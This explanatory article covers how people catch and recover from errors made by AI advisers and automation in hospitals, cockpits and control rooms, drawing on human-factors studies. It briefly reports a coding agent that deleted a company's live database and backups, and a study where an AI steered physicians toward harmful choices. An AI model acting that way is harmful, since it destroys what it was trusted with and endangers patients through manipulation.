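# How people recover from the mistakes of AI and automated advisers in high-risk work

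## What recovery from a machine's mistake involves

Recovery from a machine's mistake is the process of returning to a safe state after an AI system or older automation makes an error, before the error does harm. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have studied it since the 1970s in cockpits and industrial control rooms, and later in hospitals. An *automated adviser*, such as a program that scores hospital patients for their risk of sudden decline, gives a person an assessment or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. *Automation*, such as an autopilot, carries out part of the task itself while a person supervises. Both make mistakes, and in high-risk work the usual safeguard is the person using or supervising the machine.

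An invented case shows what a person may have to do to recover from a machine's mistake. At three in the morning on a surgical ward, a program rates a man as low risk two days after his bowel surgery. His nurse finds him confused and breathing fast, and his bedside chart shows that his breathing rate has been rising since midnight. She doubts the score, so she sits him up, starts oxygen and calls the emergency team before she knows what is wrong. The team suspects an abdominal infection. The nurse discovers that the program stopped receiving breathing rates at ten the previous evening, for him and for five other patients. The doctors start antibiotics, and the nurse reassesses the other five by hand. Half an hour later, she repeats all the man's measurements to see whether he is improving.

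The nurse's doubt about the score was *detection*, which means noticing or suspecting that the machine's output or action is wrong. The oxygen and the phone call were *stabilising actions*, standard safe steps that a person can take before any diagnosis to gain time. *Diagnosis* means working out what is wrong, how far the error reaches and what is still reliable. On this ward it had to cover the program as well as the patient, because five other patients also had stale scores. *Correction* means replacing or repairing the machine's wrong output or its effects, here with the antibiotics and the fresh assessments. The last round of measurements was a check on the correction, which could also have been wrong.

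The night could have gone badly at any of these points. The nurse might have noticed the fast breathing and put it down to pain. She might have suspected infection but reached a doctor two hours too late. If the score had been right, she could also have doubted it and made a *false alarm*, which means rejecting or overriding correct machine output.

McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, call this work error management and divide it into detecting, understanding and correcting errors. Their systematic review drew on research into automation and human error, and grouped the relevant variables into those of the automation, the person, the task, and "emergent" ones, which arise from interactions among the other three. Researchers had studied many of these variables separately, but McBride and colleagues judged that the process of error management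 itself was not well understood. Knowing what helps or hinders detection is not enough to work out how often people correct the errors they detect.

The three-part division dates back at least to 1976, when Curry and Gai split the response to a failure into detection, identification and corrective action, as Gawron recounts in *Is Something Wrong?* (2019). *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) summarises a different scheme, proposed by Jambon in 1998, in which diagnosis means both detecting and explaining an error, and recovery means planning a repair and carrying it out. A diagnosis rate under Jambon's definition therefore counts people who never detected the error as failures, so it is not comparable with a rate that covers only people who had noticed the problem.

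All three schemes put understanding before action, but people under time pressure often act first. In *Flight Deck Disturbance Management*, Nikolic and Sarter (2007) found that pilots in a simulator often detected disturbances late, seldom diagnosed them and recovered by generic means. Stabilising the situation should therefore be a separate step.

Different people can also carry out different steps. On the invented ward, the nurse detected the error and the doctors worked out the illness. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes X-ray experiments that people ran together with several AI agents, with a log of who introduced, caught and fixed each error. In between 59% and 68% of corrections, at least two participants were involved in introducing, catching and fixing the error. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human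 checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. A team can thus recover from an error that no member could have handled alone, but it can also fail because the member who noticed the error did not tell the others.

### Wrong advice, wrong action and no action

Wrong advice from a machine causes harm only through what the person then does or fails to do. To recover, the person has to find a reason to doubt the advice, form their own judgement and act on it. The main obstacle is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine fails to report. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, classes the first as errors of commission and the second as errors of omission. Both experts and novices make these errors.

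In a 2015 experiment, Wickens, Clegg, Vieane and Sebok treated incorrect advice and missing advice as different kinds of failure, and linked missing advice to complacency, where people check less for themselves. A "low risk" tag on a sick patient resembles both kinds. It gives false information, but it affects a busy nurse in the same way as an alarm that failed to sound.

By the time anyone notices that an automated system has acted wrongly, it has already changed something. The person has to stop it, undo what it did and often take over the task. There may not be time for any of this. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent that, during a routine job, deleted the live database of PocketOS and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. Even a vigilant supervisor could have done little in that time, though requiring human approval before the deletion might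 have helped. The paper also has a category for failures in which someone recognises the problem and tries to stop the agent or take over, but does not regain control.

When automation stops, there may be no wrong output to undo, but nobody is doing the task. The person has to notice the stop and then do by hand what the automation failed to do, which researchers call *return to manual*. A stop can be harder to notice than a wrong action because it may produce no sign that something is wrong. In Gawron's review, pilots missed 39 of 216 autopilot failures in which the autopilot went passive, but only 5 of 216 in which it drifted slowly off. McBride and colleagues also discuss pilots who did not realise that their automation had disengaged.

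### Why the person is often unready

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical and power plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. The operator must also monitor the automation and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can.

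An operator who takes over from the machine needs several things at once. Stabilising the plant takes manual skill, which fades without use. Diagnosing the fault takes knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people recall easily only if they use it often. The operator also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process. An operator called in by an alarm hasn't had that time and must act on minimal information. Something is usually wrong at that moment, so the plant needs unusual handling by someone more skilled and less busy than average, and the operator is likely to be neither.

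Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Later researchers restate the point as the "automation conundrum". As *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes it, the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

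People who lose track of the state of a task because a machine has been doing it are usually said to be *out of the loop*. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* uses the term for a reduced ability both to detect the system's errors and to take over from it. The term is convenient, but it covers two steps, detection and takeover, that may fail separately.

Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and plant experience, not from an experiment of her own, and her argument fits automation better than it fits advisers. A nurse with a risk score still takes pulses and talks to patients, so she keeps much of the practice that a plant operator loses. But she may lose the habit of judging risk before she sees the machine's answer. How far the argument applies to her depends on how much of the judgement she still does herself on ordinary nights. Bainbridge also recognised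 that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of experience of controlling the process and thinking about it as part of the job.

She also sorted failures by how much time they leave for a response. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For slower failures, the operator may be able to "buy time" with stabilising actions practised until they are second nature.

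### The arithmetic of recovery

Suppose that a person detects 0.8 of a machine's errors, correctly diagnoses 0.6 of those detected, and corrects 0.7 of those diagnosed in time. These figures are invented. Where each step needs the one before it, the chance of recovery is the product:

P(recovery) = P(detection) × P(diagnosis, given detection) × P(timely correction, given both)

Each factor is already conditional on the earlier steps, so the sum does not assume that they are independent.

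| Invented case | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.336 |
| Perfect detection | 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Perfect diagnosis | 0.8 × 1.0 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Perfect correction | 0.8 × 0.6 × 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Stabilising action without diagnosis | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72 |

The person recovers from only a third of the errors, even though no single step looks disastrous. Even perfect detection would raise that figure only to 0.42. A stabilising action that needs no diagnosis and works 0.9 of the time would raise it to 0.72 with no change in detection. The 0.72 includes patients who are stable but not fully recovered, since a patient on oxygen still has an infection. But the patient is safe for the moment, and diagnosis can continue with less hurry.

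The stabilising action also makes noticing the mistake more useful, because detection leads to recovery only if the later steps succeed. Raising the chance of detection from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.084 to the chance of recovery in the first chain, and 0.18 when the stabilising action is available.

*Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) gives a much more optimistic estimate. If a task fails 5% of the time, and recovery also fails 5% of the time, only 0.25% of tasks end in failure. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that recovery is as reliable as ordinary performance. With the invented chain, where the chance of recovery is 0.336, a 5% error rate leaves about 3.3% of tasks in failure, roughly thirteen times the paper's figure. The paper fairly adds that real work often offers more than one chance to recover. A second person who went through the whole chain afresh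 would raise the chance of recovery to about 0.56, but a second nurse who began by reading the same "low risk" tag would not be starting afresh and would add less.

The chain leaves out false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 low-risk scores are wrong, a nurse who catches 40 of those errors and also doubts 5% of the 950 correct scores will take about 88 stabilising actions, more than half of them for patients who did not need one. That rate is tolerable when the action is as minor as calling a colleague to the bedside, but not when it is shutting down a reactor.

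### Does skill at detection carry over?

If detection, diagnosis and correction rest on different skills, someone good at spotting a machine's errors may be no better than anyone else at repairing them. Multiplying the success rates at each step cannot show whether the skills differ, because the product would equal the overall recovery rate even if one ability drove all three.

Skill at noticing faults can be expected to carry over somewhat to diagnosing them, because both require knowing how a plant or patient should behave. But Bainbridge cited work by Duncan from 1981 for the view that practice at recognising faults is not enough to prepare people for unknown faults or for choosing corrective actions. The first of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) also suggests that these steps are separate. It compared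 aids that did more or less of the task. Return-to-manual problems appeared with the most automated aid, while automation bias appeared however much of the task the aid did.

The best test of the claim would be experiments that score detection, diagnosis and correction separately in the same people. It would count in favour if good detectors were no better than poor detectors at diagnosing and correcting the errors they noticed, or if training in detection improved only detection. The opposite results would count against the claim.

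Overall recovery rates cannot show whether people who are good at detecting a machine's errors are also better at recovering from them. A person who never notices an error cannot recover from it, so the two scores will rise together whatever the skills behind them. Comparing only the errors that people caught can also mislead, because poor detectors catch mainly the obvious ones, which may also be the easiest to diagnose. An experimenter would therefore have to give everyone errors of equal difficulty. Because early detection leaves more time for correction, the experimenter would also have to hold that time constant or alert everyone to the error at the same moment.

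## Noticing that the machine is wrong

On the invented ward, the nurse doubted the risk score because it clashed with how the patient looked and with the breathing rates on his chart. Raw data like this exposes an error only if the person has access to it and time to look. If she had judged his risk before opening the program, she could also have noticed that the score disagreed with her own judgement. Some outputs are obviously implausible, such as a drug dose ten times the usual one, and anyone who knows the work can reject them without looking anything up. A colleague may also raise a doubt, or an alarm may sound. If none of this happens, the patient gets worse, and that may lead someone to recheck the score.

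Checking whether a score is plausible, comparing it with one's own examination, and watching the outcome catch different errors. A plausibility check misses a score that is wrong but believable, which a nurse who has already examined the patient can catch. A bad outcome comes too late to prevent the first harm, and it is seldom clear evidence that the machine was wrong, because sick patients often get worse even after good advice.

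People using older automation noticed obvious errors much faster than subtle ones. Gawron describes a simulator study in which 24 pilots responded within 5 seconds when a fault rolled the aircraft violently, but took between 13 seconds and more than four minutes when the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, drifted slowly. An alarm can make a subtle failure easier to notice. In the study of passive and drifting autopilots, pilots missed fewer failures when they had a caution light. An automated adviser's errors are usually hard to notice, since a wrong score looks the same on the screen as a right one.

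### Looking at the evidence without using it

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain automation bias mainly in terms of attention. They found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. People then focus on the manual tasks and check the machine less. Automation bias depends on similar processes. Someone may skip the check altogether, or may look at the right gauge but give it too little thought to notice that it contradicts the machine.

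In a 1996 experiment that Gawron summarises, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while also looking after an engine display. They detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they handled the engine task manually, but less than 40% when they only monitored an automated system doing it. Pilots did somewhat better, but still detected less than 60%.

Researchers who study medical images draw a related distinction between failing to look at an abnormality and failing to recognise it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* defines a search error as one in which the radiologist's eyes never land on the critical part of the scan, which makes recognising the abnormality impossible. A radiologist who does look there may still fail to recognise it. Eye-tracking therefore can't prove that someone took in what they looked at, though it can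 prove that they didn't look. Similarly, a rule that makes people open the chart can't ensure that they take in its contents.

A doctor may follow a machine's wrong advice even after seeing and understanding the evidence against it, because she thinks the machine is more likely to be right. That can be a sensible policy if the machine usually outperforms her, even though it fails for this patient. Most experiments record only the final decision, which is the same whether she deliberately deferred, never looked at the evidence, or looked at it without taking it in.

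### Wrong suggestions on medical scans

Radiologists can see the scan themselves, so they should be well placed to notice a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

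| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Readers' experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct, but when they were wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced. Even the most experienced group still got over half of those cases wrong. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the scan was.

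The drop from about 80% to 20% may overstate the effect of the wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions could have raised the 80% above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. A better comparison has the same people read the same cases with and without the machine. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did this with nine readers and 20 brain scans, some of which carried false AI findings of an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. With so few readers, one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could change a group's result.

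Wrong advice also lowered accuracy in written diagnosis, where there is no image to check. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians trained in AI used advice from a language model. Those given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. This loss is much smaller than in the mammography study, but the tasks and scoring systems differ too much to conclude that the training helped.

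Sánchez (2026) reviewed this kind of evidence in *Augmentation or erosion?* and judged that it comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large the harm is or how long it lasts. The percentages are therefore uncertain, but the direction of the effect is better supported, since wrong advice pulled readers away from the right answer in all of these experiments.

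### Outcomes that contradict the machine

A physician who misses an AI's error at first might still notice it from what happens to the patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician saw the label, chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

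The first experiment involved 105 physicians. Regardless of their label, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. On average, the physicians rated it 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

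The physicians' own choices made the false labels look true. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of them had received the drug. To detect the error, a physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered at the same rate. Judging the drug's effect also required untreated patients for comparison, and the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

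The second experiment removed that excuse by using a drug that had no effect. 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the groups did equally well however the physicians treated them. The 118 physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the "barely sensitive" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when both ratings should have been 0. A physician who remembered only the patients who took the drug and got better would have recalled about 16 recoveries in the first group and 8 in the second, which would support both mistakes. Most of the evidence against them came from untreated patients. The average physician had about 19 of these in the "barely sensitive" group alone, and about 13 of them would have recovered.

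Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in ordinary internet users. In the first of the new experiments, neither physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability significantly affected how they treated the patients.

The experiments were artificial in ways that probably made the failure worse. The physicians knew only each patient's label, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Their task was also to treat patients, and testing a label properly means withholding a promising drug from people who might need it. But real outcomes are usually harder to learn from, because they arrive days or weeks later, often to a different doctor, and each patient differs in many other ways. If physicians could not recognize a false label after 60 immediate results, a hospital should not expect them to discover from routine cases that an adviser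 is subtly wrong.

### Doctors who stopped dangerous advice

The most encouraging result comes from a simulated intensive-care ward at Imperial College London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 intensive-care doctors six cases each, all involving patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room had a patient mannequin that the doctor could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart, an AI display and a researcher playing a nurse.

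The doctor examined the patient and then chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. The doctor also rated their own confidence and could ask for a senior colleague's opinion. The AI's recommended doses appeared only after these steps. The doctor could then revise their doses and ask for help again, and finally said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically. The researchers had written all the recommendations. Each doctor saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe.

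The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or about 63 of 76. The figure rises to 92% if requests for senior help count as successes, which assumes the senior doctor would have rejected the advice. The paper's abstract gives 92% as the share of clinicians who rejected unsafe advice, which makes direct rejection look more common than it was. Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, or about 44 of 152, so roughly four in ten of their stops were false alarms.

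The 92% and 29% figures can't fairly be compared, because only the first includes requests for help. Doctors asked for help in 57% of unsafe cases and 36% of safe ones. If requests counted as doubting the machine in the safe cases too, the false-alarm rate would be between 36% and 65%, depending on how often the same doctor both stopped the advice and asked for help. Many of the requests had little to do with the AI, since doctors had already asked for help in 40% of cases before seeing its advice.

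Some of the 29% may not have been mistakes. Nobody knows the ideal dose for an individual patient with sepsis, and the doctors' own first choices varied widely, so a doctor could reasonably reject a dose that a panel of specialists considered safe.

Several conditions helped the doctors notice bad recommendations. They had just committed aloud to their own doses, and the bad recommendations differed from these. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the stopping rate. The doctors worked on one patient at a time, without time pressure. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients. At the end of each case they were asked directly about stopping the AI, which does not happen on a busy ward.

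A doctor can refuse to let the machine give a dangerous dose and still prescribe something closer to it than they would have chosen alone. Doctors changed at least one of their doses in 46% of all cases after seeing the recommendation. Festor and colleagues measured how far each doctor moved from their first dose towards the machine's, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice.

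The simulation also tested whether a colleague could persuade doctors to accept unsafe advice. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to talk the doctor out of stopping the advice. Two of the 38 doctors, both juniors, changed their minds and let the unsafe recommendation through.

### How many alarms are worth raising

A doctor who stopped everything would catch every unsafe recommendation, so the 83% means little without the 29%. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, combines the two. It supposes that each recommendation gives the doctor an impression of danger, stronger on average for unsafe advice, and that the doctor stops it when the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average impressions from safe and unsafe advice, measured in standard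 deviations. If both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, then

d' = z(share of unsafe advice stopped) − z(share of safe advice stopped)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the Imperial doctors, this gives z(0.83) − z(0.29) = 0.95 + 0.55, or about 1.5. A d' of 0 would mean that they could not tell safe advice from unsafe at all. At 1.5 they could tell the two apart fairly well, but many safe recommendations still looked as worrying as unsafe ones.

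One in three recommendations was unsafe in the simulation. Suppose a real adviser gives unsafe advice only once in 100 recommendations and the doctors behave the same way. Out of 10,000 recommendations, 100 are unsafe, and the doctors stop 83 of them. They also stop 29% of the 9,900 safe ones, which is 2,871. Only 83 of their 2,954 stops, or 2.8%, are justified. The percentage is this low because nearly all the advice is safe, even though the doctors can tell safe from unsafe advice as well as before.

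They could raise their threshold and stop less often. If d' stays at 1.5, fewer false alarms mean more missed errors:

| Share of safe advice stopped | Unsafe advice caught, out of 100 | Safe advice stopped, out of 9,900 | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 83 | 2,871 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 45 | 495 | 8% |
| 1% | 21 | 99 | 17% |

Even the strictest doctor in this table is wrong five out of every six times they stop, and misses four-fifths of the dangerous advice. To catch 83 of the 100 dangerous pieces of advice and be right half the times they stop, doctors would need a d' of about 3.3, more than twice the Imperial figure.

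The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. At the Imperial doctors' threshold, unsafe advice was about 0.74 times as likely as safe advice to produce a borderline impression. With 99 safe recommendations for every unsafe one, stopping that readily is worthwhile only if missing an unsafe recommendation does at least about 134 times (99 ÷ 0.74) as much harm as stopping a safe one. In the simulation, which had two safe recommendations for every unsafe one, the ratio needed was only 2.7. A ratio of 134 is quite plausible when a missed error could kill someone and a stop takes only a minute of a colleague's time.

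### Why rare errors are harder to catch

When targets become rare, people tend to need stronger evidence before they report one, so they miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner that first drew wide attention to it, people found about 93% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 70% when only 1% did.

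Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect in working radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, under invented names. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed only 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

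Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. The radiologists' false alarm rate was also lower in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, though not statistically significantly so. Calculated from their figures, d' is about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. A higher threshold therefore does not explain the whole difference in performance, and something about ordinary clinical work may have made the cancers harder to tell from healthy tissue.

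In the wider literature, people seem to miss rare targets mainly because their threshold for reporting one changes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier meta-analysis which found that rarity shifts people's thresholds but leaves their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, largely unchanged. It also describes a model with two thresholds, in which people looking for rare targets demand more evidence before they call something a target and give up searching sooner. Someone checking a reliable adviser, whose errors are rare, might likewise need a more glaring contradiction before they object, and might close the chart before they reach it.

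Feedback may teach people to expect so few errors. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. The effect could therefore be weaker for a nurse who rarely hears what became of her low-risk patients than for a supervisor who watches an autopilot perform correctly every minute.

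People do not always miss more targets when targets are rare, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase in misses, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and that it has been hard to reduce.

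All this work concerns rare objects in images, and people may not respond to a machine's rare errors in quite the same way. But the automation conundrum suggests a similar effect, and in an experiment that Gawron describes, people detected a smaller share of failures when the automation was more reliable. The high error rates in the advice experiments therefore probably made detection look better than it would be in practice. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study and in a third of the Imperial cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

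A more reliable machine can be safer overall even when its users miss a larger share of its errors. If a machine errs 30 times in 100 and people miss half the errors, 15 get through. If it errs once in 100 and people miss nine errors in ten, fewer than one gets through on average. The second machine's users would still look much worse in a count of the errors they caught.

### Why some doctors noticed and others did not

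The Imperial doctors formed their own judgement before they saw the advice. In contrast, the mammography readers had the suggestion available when they rated each scan, and the physicians in the label experiments saw the label before any evidence about the patient. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Judging first is therefore a likely reason for the Imperial doctors' success.

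The size of the errors is just as likely a reason. An extreme dose is implausible to anyone who prescribes the drug, while competent radiologists disagree every day about whether a mammogram should be rated one category lower. The studies also used different measures. Festor and colleagues asked whether the doctor would block the advice, whereas Dratsch and colleagues scored the radiologist's final answer. The Imperial doctors look less resistant to bad advice when judged by their final doses, because unsafe advice still changed them. None of these experiments varied the order, the size of the error and the time available separately, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

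Experience helped most when people could read the evidence for themselves. Very experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions on mammograms, and false AI findings did not change their ratings of brain scans. A reader who has seen thousands of scans can recognise a normal artery without help and compare that judgement with the machine's answer.

In the Imperial simulation, experience affected how often doctors asked for a second opinion more than how often they stopped unsafe advice. Doctors with less than five years in intensive care stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and their seniors stopped 83%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, against 28% for the seniors. Counting those requests, the juniors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe advice and the seniors 91%. The juniors' performance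 therefore depends on a senior doctor being free to answer and not simply accepting the machine's advice.

Experience gave much less protection when there was nothing familiar to recognise. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' first experiment had worked for 13 years on average, but none had ever treated the invented disease, and the false labels misled them much as they had misled lay people. The radiologists in the screening clinic had 5 to 30 years of experience reading breast scans, but still missed cancers that they or their colleagues could find in the laboratory. Experience may not protect against deliberate manipulation either. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), an AI instructed to steer 225 physicians towards harmful choices raised their rate of harmful decisions from 2% to 49%, with no clear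 protection from clinical experience.

Knowing patients well is also different from knowing how the machine fails. The nurse on the invented ward could recognise a sick man, but she would not have known from experience that the five other patients had stale scores if they still looked well.

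## Working out what has gone wrong

To find the five other patients with stale scores, the nurse had to ask why the first score was wrong. Finding the source of a fault helps to establish what else it affects and what is still reliable. The fault may be in the program, in the data it received or in the person's reading of the screen. On the invented ward, the fault was in the data, as the program calculated scores as designed but used breathing rates that were hours old.

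Where the fault lies determines who else is at risk. If the nurse had misread the screen, the mistake would have affected one patient. Missing data affects everyone whose readings reach the program by the same route, and she can check them all within the hour. If the program underrates infection after bowel surgery, it may have misjudged every patient who has had that surgery since the hospital installed it, including some who have gone home.

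An opaque adviser, which gives a score without showing how it was calculated, makes it harder to work out what has gone wrong. "Low risk" looks the same on the screen whether the program has a bad model or bad data. It can also be a fair assessment of a patient who then gets worse. If a program correctly gives 1,000 patients a 2% risk, about 20 of them will deteriorate, and the program will seem wrong to their nurses. Telling bad luck from a bad model requires comparing many scores with many outcomes, which nobody can do at the bedside.

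Unless the nurse knows what data each program uses, she also can't tell which other sources share the fault. A second program that reads the same chart will agree with the first even if the chart is wrong, while a breathing rate counted by hand is independent evidence. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) describes a similar problem in cockpits, where interfaces have left crews with an incomplete understanding of what the automation was doing, even when it was working as designed.

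### Doctors who rejected advice without investigating it

A person can reject bad advice without working out what is wrong with it, and the intensive-care doctors at Imperial College London seem to have done so. Festor and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the 38 doctors, to count fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Once the recommendation appeared, the doctors fixated about 37% more often on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. They did not look significantly more at the patient's chart or the monitor. Festor and colleagues saw no outward sign that the doctors wanted to "debug" the advice.

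The screen also offered four explanations of each recommendation, which covered how far the recommended dose outscored the alternatives, its predicted effect on the patient's risk of death, the five pieces of data that counted most, and the three training cases with the most influence. Doctors made an average of 94 fixations on the explanations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*). The difference was not statistically significant, though the sample was too small to rule out a real one. Doctors rated the explanations as useful overall, at 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of individual explanations did not correlate with how much they looked at them. Asking doctors whether they find explanations useful therefore can't establish that they use them.

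Eye tracking may have missed some of the checking, since the doctors could have reviewed their own examination from memory. They also had little reason to investigate, because the made-up advice contained no real fault to find and they could reject an extreme overdose just by comparing the machine's dose with their own.

The same comparison would fail if the chart were wrong. A doctor and a program that both rely on a wrong blood pressure reading may agree on a dangerous dose. Even when the doctor rejects the advice, nobody knows whether the program will make the same error with the next patient.

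### Pilots who recovered without a diagnosis

Nikolic and Sarter studied the whole course of recovery, in a setting where the problem kept developing while pilots thought about it. Twelve airline pilots each flew a one-hour simulator scenario with a copilot who was working for the researchers. The scenario included three difficult tasks and events involving the automation, chosen because they were likely to make pilots act wrongly or misjudge the situation. The researchers compared each pilot's actions with an ideal way of handling the disturbance. Afterwards, they questioned the pilots to find out how well they understood the system.

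The pilots often detected problems late and rarely diagnosed them, so they seldom followed the ideal path. Their generic ways of recovering were often inefficient, and they relied on high levels of automation to manage the consequences. An earlier conference paper, *Beyond Automation Surprises* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2005), reports that the pilots flew the Boeing 747-400 and completed the scenario successfully overall. They could therefore usually do without a diagnosis, at least in an hour of simulated flight.

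Nikolic and Sarter attributed the lack of diagnosis to gaps in the pilots' knowledge of the system and to lack of time. These causes probably made each other worse, since a pilot who doesn't know how the automation works needs longer to explain what it has done. Late detection also took up some of the available time. The conference paper attributed part of this delay to the feedback pilots got from the automation, and found that the delay made the disturbances more severe. *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery* (2014), a Dutch aerospace study, supports the first cause. It concluded that crews could perform significantly better with more technical knowledge of the automation and a better grasp of the diagnostic procedures, combined with suitable trust.

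Using more automation to recover is reasonable if the system is working properly and the pilot gave it the wrong instruction, because the autopilot can bring the aircraft back while the pilot corrects the instruction. Using more automation is a poor choice if the automation is working from false data, because the pilot is then handing more of the flight to the part that has gone wrong. The pilot can't know which situation applies without diagnosing the problem.

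### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The aircraft had conventional automation, not AI. The trouble began with faulty airspeed readings, probably because ice crystals had blocked the speed probes. The autopilot disconnected when the readings stopped agreeing.

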